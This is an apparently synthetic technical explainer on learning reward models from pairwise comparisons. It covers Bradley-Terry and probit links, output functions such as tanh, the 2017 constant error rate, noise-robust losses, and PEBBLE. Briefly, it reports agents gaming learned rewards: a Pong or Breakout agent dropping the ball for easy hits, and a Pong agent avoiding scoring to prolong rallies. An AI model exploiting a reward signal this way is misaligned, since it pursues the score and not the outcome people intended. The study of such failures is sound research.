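# Output functions and preference models in learning rewards from pairwise comparisons

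## How comparisons become rewards

A reward model is a learned function that scores a piece of behaviour, such as two seconds of a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer to a question. A higher score means better behaviour. Engineers use reward models when nobody can write the goal as a formula. They usually fit the model to comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two examples. The wider practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a common stage in making chat assistants.

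*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough version of that function often scores well without doing what anyone wanted. But someone who watches two attempts can usually tell which was better.

Once the reward model exists, it has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards whatever earns more. The learned score takes the place of the reward that a game or a simulator would normally supply. With language models, developers add a brake. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes it, training maximises

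expected reward − λ × (divergence from the reference policy)

The reference policy is the model that training starts from. The divergence measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

The other use, best-of-N sampling, needs no further training. The developer generates several answers to one question, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists this method alongside reinforcement learning. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-N sampling, but their sizes also matter in reinforcement learning, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ.

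### Why people compare instead of rating

Ratings seem to be better data than comparisons. A mark out of 100 carries more information than a choice between two items, and subtracting one rating from another gives a comparison.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested whether comparisons derived from numerical answers are as accurate as comparisons people make directly. They set seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, recruited 100 workers for each, and randomly assigned each worker to give either numbers or comparisons. Then they converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate than converted ones in six of the seven tasks, including judging the areas of circles (6% against 17%), the pitch of piano notes (20% against 29%) and spelling mistakes (40% against 42%).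 The exception was rating advertising taglines, a task with no right answer, where "error" meant disagreement between workers. Comparing was also faster than giving numbers in all seven tasks. The likely explanation is that people do not compare two things by rating each and subtracting.

A more recent test also kept the judges the same. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts to each category of painting. Agreement between experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. However, a ranking built from comparisons has "arbitrary units", so the researchers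 needed the ratings on which experts agreed to place it on a scale from 1 to 5.

Comparisons are noisy. In the user study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference between 74% and 59% could be chance, though one would expect people to be more consistent when their preference is stronger. A reward model therefore cannot treat each judgment as a fact about which item is better. It needs a formula for how likely a judge is to pick each item, and the formula should make choices more consistent as the difference in quality grows.

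### Network, output function, link

Three design decisions go into a reward model, and published descriptions often run them together.

The network takes the behaviour as input. For text, it is normally a language model with a small added layer that converts the model's last internal state into one number.

The output function is the last operation applied to that number before it is used as the reward. If there is none, the output is linear and the reward can take any value. A tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1, and a sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1.

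The preference model is the assumed formula for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another. The models in this section subtract the second item's score from the first's, then pass this score gap through an increasing function, called the link, that returns a probability.

Output functions and links are easy to confuse because both can use the same S-shaped curve, the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An output function, where the curve is usually called the sigmoid, applies it to one item and returns a reward, while a link applies it to the difference between two items' scores and returns a probability. Lambert at one point describes a reward model's output as a probability that a text is of high quality, but the standard network in the same book has a linear output, and a probability of preference appears only when the link is applied to two scores.

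The choice of output function also limits the probabilities that the preference model can predict. If a sigmoid output keeps every reward between 0 and 1, two rewards can differ by at most 1, and the logistic link turns a gap of 1 into a probability of about 0.73. The model therefore cannot predict a preference with near-certainty, even when almost all judgments favor one option.

### From strengths to the logistic link

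The usual preference model is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength w and makes the probability of winning a share of the total:

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. The formula is the two-item case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, in which the probability of choosing an item from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of all items in the set. Christiano and colleagues also compare it to the Elo rating system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict the result of a game.

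Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network that can output any number. The remedy is to write each strength as w = e^s, where s is the score, and to divide top and bottom by e^(s(A)):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d), with d = s(A) − s(B)

The preference probability depends only on d, the gap between the two rewards. This gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 0 means an even chance and a gap of 1.39 means odds of about four to one.

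If two answers have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is 0.82. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the gap nor the prediction. Doubling both scores, to 4.0 and 1.0, increases the gap to 3.0 and the prediction to 0.95.

### Where the noise comes from

The formula for strengths doesn't explain why a judge would ever pick the weaker item. A second derivation explains this by assuming that the judge perceives each item's score plus a random error and picks the item whose perceived score is higher. Economists call this a random utility model. A wins when B's error minus A's error is less than d, so the link is the cumulative distribution function of that difference, and the choice of error distribution determines it.

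Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the two standard cases. One uses independent errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which an error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Fix A's error at x. Then A wins if B's error falls below x + d, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−x−d)). Averaging over all values of x, and substituting t = e^(−x), gives

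P(A beats B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

which is Bradley-Terry again.

The other case uses Gaussian errors. The difference between two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so the link becomes the cumulative normal distribution, Φ (the probit link). If each error has standard deviation τ, the difference has standard deviation τ√2, and P(A beats B) = Φ(d/(τ√2)). This is the Thurstone model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927. Shah and colleagues treat both models as instances of one form, F(score gap / noise level), where F must satisfy F(x) = 1 − F(−x) so that the order of the items makes no difference.

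The logistic and probit links give similar predictions unless the gap between two items is large. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Under the logistic link the odds multiply, so four to one times four to one gives sixteen to one, and A should beat C 94.1% of the time. Under the probit link an 80% chance corresponds to a gap of 0.84 noise units, so A and C are 1.68 units apart and A should beat C 95.4% of the time. Even if both 80% figures were known exactly, it would take well over a thousand comparisons of A with C to tell those predictions apart. If a fourth item, D, loses to C 80% of the time, the logistic link predicts that D beats A once in 65 comparisons, while the probit link predicts once in about 173.

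The logistic link is the usual choice because it is convenient and, as Sun and colleagues note, because it fit better in work on rating competitors in games. This is weak evidence that it describes how people judge essays. Hardly any reward-modelling data could test whether it does, since each answer typically appears in just one comparison.

The source of the noise is also unclear. In the reading that Sun and colleagues call canonical, each annotator answers consistently, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who reversed their own choices after three days do not fit this reading. The formula is compatible with either source of noise, but the source affects what a small gap between two rewards means. The gap may reflect two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or many people who barely care.

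### Fitting the scores

Training adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities match the judgments. For each comparison, let z be 1 if the judge picked A and 0 if the judge picked B, and let P be the predicted probability of A. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −[z log P + (1 − z) log(1 − P)]

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's choice. Minimising its total over the data is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. If A is the preferred item, the loss simplifies to −log σ(d), or equivalently log(1 + e^(−d)), and both forms are common in language-model work. The loss can also handle ties. Christiano and colleagues set z to one half when the judge called two clips equally good, and discarded the pair when the judge could not compare them.

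With the logistic link, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is just P − z, the prediction minus the outcome. In terms of the network's parameters θ,

∇L = (P − z) × (∇s(A) − ∇s(B)), with gradients taken over θ

With the earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the loss is 0.20 if the judge prefers the first answer, and a gradient of magnitude 0.18 widens the gap. If the judge prefers the second, the loss is 1.70 and a gradient of magnitude 0.82 narrows the gap. Training therefore adjusts the scores more when the judge prefers the lower-scored answer. When the preference is clear, the gradient never quite reaches zero, so the scores can grow without limit unless something restrains them.

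The choice of link also affects how strongly one comparison changes the rewards. With a logistic link, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward gap d never exceeds 1 in size, however wrong the prediction. With a probit link, the gradient is φ(d)/Φ(d) when A is preferred, where φ is the normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. When the prediction is badly wrong, this grows roughly in proportion to |d|. A single careless judgment on an easy pair therefore affects a probit model more than a logistic one.

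For language models, it is essential that the gradient updates the shared parameters θ rather than a separate score for each item. A public leaderboard has enough comparisons to fit separate scores. One arena that Sun and colleagues describe, for example, ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model is trained on perhaps half as many comparisons as answers, and later has to score answers that no judge ever saw. It can do this only because the same parameters score every answer, so a judgment about one answer also changes the scores of similar ones.

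### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons can't determine the zero point of the scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the predicted probabilities, unchanged. Shah and colleagues set the zero point by requiring the scores to sum to zero. Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the agent on them. Both zero points are conventions, and the judges' choices provide no evidence for one over the other.

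Scores share a common zero only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. For language models, annotators usually compare answers to the same question, so each question's scores have their own unknown zero. Rawat works through a small example in which an owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. Rawat starts from known rewards, finds the best policy under a divergence penalty, and then derives a set of rewards from that policy.

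| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Both sets of rewards predict the same preferences because they have the same gap between keeping and replacing the engine at each mileage, 1.5 at one and 0.7 at the other. But keeping the engine was worth far more at low mileage than at high mileage in the original rewards, and it is worth slightly less in the recovered ones.

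Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a question doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which compares answers to one question. It doesn't change the best policy under the penalised objective either, because it shifts all the answers' scores equally. It does matter when someone uses raw scores to compare answers to different questions, for instance by discarding everything below a fixed threshold. It also matters in tasks where episodes vary in length, since a constant added at every step raises or lowers the total reward of longer episodes more than that of shorter ones.

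Once the noise level is fixed, comparisons can determine the scale of the scores. Predicted probabilities depend on the gap between two scores divided by the noise level, so doubling the scores and the noise together changes no prediction. The usual Bradley-Terry formula implicitly sets the noise level to one, which gives the scores a unit. Shah and colleagues assume a known noise level in their theory, and for their crowdsourced data they searched for the value that best predicted held-out comparisons.

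The scale of the rewards thus depends on how inconsistent the judges are. A gap of 1.5 between two answers means that the judges split 82 to 18. A more careful panel with half the noise would split 95 to 5 on the same answers, and a model fitted to its choices would give a gap of 3.0. The difference in quality would be the same, but a developer who kept the same λ would in effect halve the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

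## Christiano et al. 2017: summed rewards and a fixed error rate

The judges in Christiano et al. (2017) compared video clips, but the agent needed a reward at every time step. Christiano and colleagues therefore treated a clip's score as the sum of the rewards at its steps. Each clip showed a segment, a short sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Segments lasted 1.5 seconds for simulated robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) for Atari games.

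Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned from the current reward estimate. A program picked pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a judge. The reward network was refitted to the judgments as they came in.

### A reward for every step

The network has a linear output. Adding up the rewards in a segment gives its partial return, R, and a softmax turns two partial returns into a probability:

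P(first preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with partial returns as the scores. The sum is undiscounted, which implies that the judge doesn't care whether the good part of a clip comes early or late. Christiano and colleagues thought discounting would also have been reasonable. Later researchers questioned whether people judge clips by the reward collected in them.

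A single comparison can't show which step led to the preference. The loss has the same gradient with respect to every step's reward in a clip, so if the judge prefers a Pong clip in which the agent scores a point, training at first raises the predicted reward for all 25 steps. The network can learn which steps matter only over many comparisons, because scoring frames appear repeatedly in preferred clips, while other frames appear in both preferred and rejected clips.

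Summing also makes predictions more confident for longer clips, because small differences in reward add up. If one clip's reward is 0.1 higher per step, the gap after 25 steps is 2.5 and the predicted probability that it is preferred is 92%. After 60 steps, the probability is 99.8%.

### Three networks, one reward

Christiano and colleagues added to this basic scheme by training an ensemble of three networks, each on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set. For each network, they also held out a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) to check for overfitting. They adjusted a penalty on large weights during training to keep the loss on the held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This penalty helps stop scores from growing without limit when a preference is clear, so the spread of a network's rewards depends on the penalty as well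 as on the judges.

The system normalised each network's rewards before averaging them. Three networks with different samples and penalties can end up with different spreads of rewards, and in a raw average, a network whose rewards varied five times as much as the others' would largely determine the result. But if a network has learned almost nothing, normalising stretches its tiny differences until they count as much as those of the other networks. The link also no longer turns gaps between rewards into the right probabilities once the rewards are normalised.

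Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. They chose 0.05 so that they could keep the training settings that suited the real game rewards, but they could equally have changed the learning rate and the bonus that encourages the agent to explore. Shifting the mean to zero was harmless because the agent could not gain from longer or shorter episodes. They had removed episode endings, replacing them with penalties in nearly every task. The reason they gave was that the agent could learn part of the task from an episode that stops when the robot falls over.

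The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the judges. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks disagreed most. When a judge called two clips equal, the label put half its weight on each, which trained the networks to give them similar partial returns. Ties are common in games where points are rare, since both clips may contain none.

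### A judge who sometimes answers at random

The last addition changes the link. Under plain Bradley-Terry, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because a person can press the wrong key on an easy pair as well as on a hard one. They assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a sequel by an overlapping team, wrote out the formula:

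P(first preferred) = 0.9 σ(d) + 0.05, with d = R₁ − R₂

Half of the random answers are correct by chance, so the rule is equivalent to flipping each answer with 5% probability. The predicted probability therefore stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The rewards remain unbounded because the rule changes the link function, not the output function.

When the judge picks the clip that the model scores lower, the plain Bradley-Terry loss grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores. With the error rate, the loss can't exceed −log 0.05, which is about 3.0. Let P be the plain logistic probability of the judge's choice. The plain gradient with respect to the gap has size 1 − P, and the error rate multiplies it by 0.9P / (0.9P + 0.05). As P goes to zero, so does this factor, and the gradient goes to zero instead of approaching 1 in size.

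| Gap against the judge's choice | Loss, plain | Loss, with error rate | Gradient, plain | Gradient, with error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 1.70 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The gradient peaks at about 0.63, near a gap of 1.5, and then fades. A judgment that mildly contradicts the model therefore still changes it, but one that strongly contradicts it has little effect because it is treated as a human error. This works well if the model is right. If the model is confidently wrong, however, correct labels also have little effect, so the mistake is slow to undo.

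The rule also increases the fitted gaps between rewards. When 90% of judges agree about a pair, plain Bradley-Terry fits a gap of 2.20, while the modified link fits 2.83 because it treats part of the disagreement as error. If more than 95% agree, no finite gap fits, and only the penalty on weights limits the rewards.

### What the labels achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the system on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure success. They compared human judges with a simulated teacher, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

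On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human labels were typically only slightly less effective than 700 synthetic ones. Depending on the task, a human label was worth between half a synthetic label and a whole one. However, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers told judges to prefer a robot standing upright. With 700 synthetic labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and with 1,400 they slightly outperformed it. The researchers guess that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

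Atari was harder, but with 5,500 human labels, agents improved substantially on most of the seven games, often about as much as with 3,300 synthetic labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent rarely overtook other cars by chance. Training on human labels worked better there than ordinary reinforcement learning because the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human result comes from a single run, and on two of the robot tasks the judge was one of the researchers, so small differences between the results for human and synthetic labels mean little.

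The system also worked where no reward function was available. One of the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

Mistakes explain only part of the gap between people and the simulated teacher. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human judges erred 5% to 10% of the time, so the 2017 rule, which assumes 5% of answers are flipped, is at the low end of that range. When they added errors at these rates to synthetic labels, performance fell only slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and an assumed error rate does not correct for that. As a result, the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

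### What the ablations tested

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Christiano and colleagues ran their ablations with synthetic labels, using 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for nearly every Atari run.

On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips for the same number of labels. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame, and people needed a moment to understand even a very short one. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clip length at which judging time had started to rise in proportion to length.

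Christiano et al. also replaced comparisons with regression, training the network to predict each segment's true total reward. Regression had strictly more information but did much worse on the robot tasks. This is probably because true rewards varied widely in size, which makes them hard to predict, while a comparison needs only the difference in reward between two segments. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

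Collecting all the labels at the start worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

The evidence for the ensemble is weaker. Choosing pairs on which the networks disagreed made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found this method no better than choosing pairs at random, and dropped the ensemble because it slowed training. Averaging over several networks can still be worthwhile when labels are scarce, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method that uses three networks for that reason.

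No ablation isolated the error rate, the normalisation, the treatment of ties, the logistic link or the linear output. Christiano and colleagues wrote that early experiments had shown the error rate to be helpful, but they reported no run without it. Their ablations were unlikely to show its value, because the simulated teacher never made a mistake. Ibarz and colleagues did simulate mistakes, but they kept the error rate throughout. It is still an optional setting in imitation, an open-source library for learning rewards. The support for it is still mostly the argument that people occasionally slip, even when the comparison is easy.

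### Losses built for wrong labels

Random errors shrink score gaps. If careful judges would split 95 to 5 on a pair, the gap is 2.94. Flipping 16% of the labels at random changes the split to about 81 to 19 and the gap to 1.42. The better item still scores higher, so best-of-N sampling may not suffer, but reinforcement learning receives a weaker signal. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports results for plain Bradley-Terry reward models trained on a public set of chatbot comparisons with up to half the labels swapped. The average gap halved at 16% swapped labels for one model and at 33% for a larger one. Accuracy did not follow the same curve, so a developer who watches only accuracy could miss the shrinking gaps.

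Much recent work on label errors concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the logistic loss to scores computed from a language model's own probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. The mathematics of the link function is the same in both cases. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared the main corrections for label errors by the weight each gives to a comparison in the gradient. In the table below, ε is the assumed share of flipped labels, P is again the plain logistic probability of the judge's choice, and the last two columns use ε = 0.05. The last row is a loss from a separate line of work.

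| Loss | Gradient weight | Wrong label, gap of 5 | Right label, gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 1 − P | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 1 − P − ε | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Debiased ("robust DPO") | 1 − P + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Constant error rate (2017) | (1 − P) × (1 − 2ε)P / ((1 − 2ε)P + ε) | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid loss | P(1 − P) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Label smoothing is easy to mistake for the 2017 rule because it uses the same numbers. It trains the plain logistic prediction towards a target of 0.95 instead of 1. That stops gaps growing too large, hence the negative weight in the last column, but a wrong label on an easy pair pulls almost as hard as before. The debiased loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, subtracts the contribution that flipped labels would make on average:

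[(1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

With infinite data and the correct ε, this recovers the clean-label loss exactly. But on any single wrong label, it pushes the model in the wrong direction slightly more strongly than plain DPO does.

Experiments broadly fit the table. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) flipped 30% of a simulated teacher's labels on four robot tasks. With label smoothing, success at pressing a button rose only from 22% to 28%, and success at hammering fell from 9% to 4%. Mean absolute error, whose gradient fades in the same way as the sigmoid loss's, raised button-pressing success to 71%, though it helped a walking robot much less. Their own method reached 80% on button-pressing. It discards comparisons whose labels are too improbable under the model, and reverses a label when the model gives the teacher's choice a probability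 below 0.001.

The sigmoid loss, 1 − P, has the advantage that nobody needs to know the error rate. It belongs to a family of symmetric losses, in which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant K. If a reward function has average loss L on clean labels, its average loss after random flips is

(1 − ε)L + ε(K − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + εK

With the sigmoid loss, the reward function that is best on clean labels is also best on noisy ones, as long as ε is below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to errors that favour one side, and proves that the best reward function ranks items correctly. But the sigmoid loss doesn't capture the strength of a preference. It keeps widening the reward gap for any majority, so a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split look alike.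 The 2017 rule is a compromise between the logistic and sigmoid losses. As ε rises from zero towards one half, its gradient changes from the plain logistic shape to a scaled-down version of the sigmoid loss's.

Nishimori and colleagues then trained a small language model on comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. A judge model preferred its answers to reference answers 60.7% of the time with the sigmoid loss, 55.5% with plain DPO and 55.2% with the debiased loss, even though the debiased loss was given the true error rate. But the sigmoid loss also beat plain DPO without any flipped labels, by 63.3% to 60.3%. Either the original data already contained many errors, or more than half of the sigmoid loss's advantage over plain DPO is unrelated to label errors.

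### Errors that are not random

A constant error rate assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. Xu and colleagues kept the 2017 formula but gave each pair its own ε, which a small logistic model predicts from features such as answer length. The method ignores a comparison when ε is one half, and can learn the reverse preference when ε is higher. With 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained this way ordered 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for plain DPO and 65.7% for label smoothing.

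This apparently large gain came from a test that suited the method. The artificial errors were generated with a logistic model of answer features, and the method estimates error rates with a logistic model of answer length. The proof that it finds the right error rates assumes that the preference probabilities are already correct, which is what training is supposed to achieve. Xu and colleagues also did not test the formula with one fixed ε, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the fading gradient and how much from the separate rates. Estimating error rates from the data may be fragile in general, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns.

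The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested Cheng and colleagues' filter on several patterns of error. With 40% of labels flipped at random, a simulated cheetah still earned a return of 309. When the same share of errors fell on pairs that looked alike and for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, the return was 0.04. The filter looks for labels that the reward model considers improbable, so it can't catch errors on pairs where the model rates both labels about equally likely.

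Errors on close pairs can also do little harm. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the judge in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The model was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on nearly identical images, but the agent still learned far better than with random errors at the same rate (a return of −201 against −2,237). Plain Bradley-Terry already allows for mistakes on close pairs, and the constant error rate was meant to account for mistakes on easy ones.

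Labelling errors that follow an irrelevant feature are worse than random ones because they can change what the reward model favours. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated label flips concentrated along a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had a skewed distribution, the learned preference turned away from the true one. Giving less weight to suspect labels reduced the angle of error only from 0.591 to 0.566, and with 40% of the labels flipped, no method recovered the right direction.

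Some measured error rates are too high to be explained by occasional slips. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge backflips, and the students disagreed with an expert-written reward function almost 40% of the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports two sets of human comparisons of a robot hand handling a pen, which disagreed with the true reward 55% and 60% of the time. Random guessing would produce only 50% disagreement, so these people were probably judging by some standard of their own, and no ε below one half can describe their choices.

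## PEBBLE and B-Pref: rewards bounded by tanh, and simulated teachers

Christiano and colleagues left their reward network's output linear and rescaled the rewards afterwards. Much of the later work on simulated robots instead ends the network in a tanh, which keeps the reward for every step between −1 and 1. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) established this practice with an algorithm of the same name, designed to get more out of each comparison.

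PEBBLE's agent first explores without a teacher, earning a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. A teacher then compares clips of its behaviour, and the reward network learns from the answers through the plain Bradley-Terry formula on partial returns, without the 2017 error rate. The agent trains on all its past experience as well as its latest actions. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent that learned from the true reward, using 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, fell short of its own true-reward benchmark. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same bounded reward network, so this difference is not evidence for tanh.

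### Why the scores need a limit

The PEBBLE paper's only stated reason for using tanh and an ensemble of three networks is that they make reward learning more stable. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) give a more specific reason for tanh in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They restrict the range of the reward because many reward functions agree with the same preferences.

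The problem is worst when the labels never conflict. Suppose a simulated teacher always picks the clip with the higher true return. If a reward function ranks every pair correctly, multiplying it by 10 preserves the ranking and lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. When the preferred clip scores 1 higher than the other, the loss is log(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.31. A gap of 2 reduces the loss to 0.13, and a gap of 10 reduces it to 0.00005. No finite set of scores minimises the loss, so fitting pushes the scores towards infinity.

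Conflicting labels keep the reward gap d between two segments from growing indefinitely. If judges split 95 to 5 on a pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, because a larger gap adds more loss on the five dissenting labels than it removes on the other 95. With consistent labels, only the end of training and any penalty the designer adds limit the gap. Under plain gradient descent, the gap would grow slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates, because the gradient shrinks like e^(−d). But PEBBLE uses the Adam optimiser, which enlarges small gradients, and it keeps training the same network through many rounds of feedback.

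Tanh limits the scale of the rewards but does not fix their zero point. This does little harm because episodes in these benchmarks have a fixed length. Tanh also gives the three networks in the ensemble the same maximum, which limits how much any one of them can dominate the average.

### How much the bound restricts predictions

If each item is a single step, the two rewards can differ by at most 2. The logistic link turns a gap of 2 into a probability of 88%, so the model can't predict a stronger preference. It can't fit a true 95% preference, which needs a gap of 2.94.

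Clips relax this limit because the model sums the rewards. PEBBLE used clips of 50 steps for walking tasks and 10 for robot-arm tasks.

| Steps per clip | Largest gap | Highest predicted preference | Average difference per step for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 2.94 (out of reach) |
| 10 | 20 | over 99.99% | 0.29 |
| 25 | 50 | over 99.99% | 0.12 |
| 50 | 100 | over 99.99% | 0.06 |

With 50 steps, a 95% preference needs an average reward difference per step of only 3% of the available range. The cap hardly matters if one clip is slightly better throughout, as when one robot walks faster than another. It still matters if the clips differ at only one moment. Suppose two 50-step clips are identical except that a robot drops an object in one of them. If the predicted rewards differ only at a single step, the gap between the totals is again at most 2, which limits the predicted preference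 to 88%. A stronger preference requires spreading the penalty over neighbouring steps.

Lee and colleagues tested different clip lengths on a four-legged walking robot and found longer clips more useful than single steps. They suggest that longer clips give the reward model more context. The tanh output may also have contributed, because it caps the predicted probability of a preference between single steps at 88%, while their simulated teacher was perfectly consistent.

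### Saturation

A tanh flattens near its limits. Its slope is 1 − r², where r is the output, so the slope is 1 at an output of 0, 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. The gradient that reaches the network for one step's reward is

(P − z) × (1 − r²)

with the opposite sign for steps in the second clip. A surprising judgment about a step with a reward of 0.99 therefore has only a fiftieth of the effect it would have at 0. The 2017 error rate also weakens some gradients, but only for judgments that strongly contradict the model. Saturation weakens every judgment about steps with extreme rewards, including correct judgments about behaviour the model has misread.

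Even with a tanh output, training can still push the number that enters the tanh towards infinity. With 50-step clips, the loss usually flattens before this matters, because a gap of 10 between the clips' total rewards needs an average difference of only 0.2 per step, and by then the gradient with respect to the gap is below 0.00005. With one-step items, that gradient never falls below about 0.12 on a consistent pair. Training therefore keeps pushing the two outputs apart until nearly every step has a reward of either −1 or 1, and the reward no longer separates good behaviour from excellent behaviour.

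An agent that keeps improving can also use up the range of rewards. Suppose each new gait beats the previous one in 95% of comparisons between 50-step clips. Each improvement then needs another 0.06 of reward per step, so the range from −1 to 1 can fit 33 improvements. It can fit 16 with 25-step clips and six with 10-step clips. If the network already gives the current gait 0.9 with 50-step clips, the next can have 0.96, but the one after that would need 1.02. The network then has to lower the rewards of all the earlier gaits, starting in a region where its gradients are weak.

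### When old experience gets new rewards

These shifts matter more in PEBBLE than in the 2017 system because PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which reuses experience collected by earlier versions of the agent. SAC stores each step with its reward. After the reward network changes, the stored rewards are out of date, and an agent trained on them would be learning from several reward functions at once. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by using algorithms that discard old experience.

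PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward after each update of the reward network. When Lee and colleagues removed this relabelling, performance on the four-legged robot fell considerably.

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards but not the critic, the part of SAC that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The critic has learned from the old rewards and needs time to adjust. The tanh bound helps by limiting how large the total reward can be. PEBBLE discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so rewards between −1 and 1 can add up to at most 100 in either direction. With a linear output, the rewards could all double after a round of feedback, leaving the critic's estimates half as large as they should be. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for varied actions, so if the weight on that bonus stays the same, doubling the rewards halves the relative incentive to explore.

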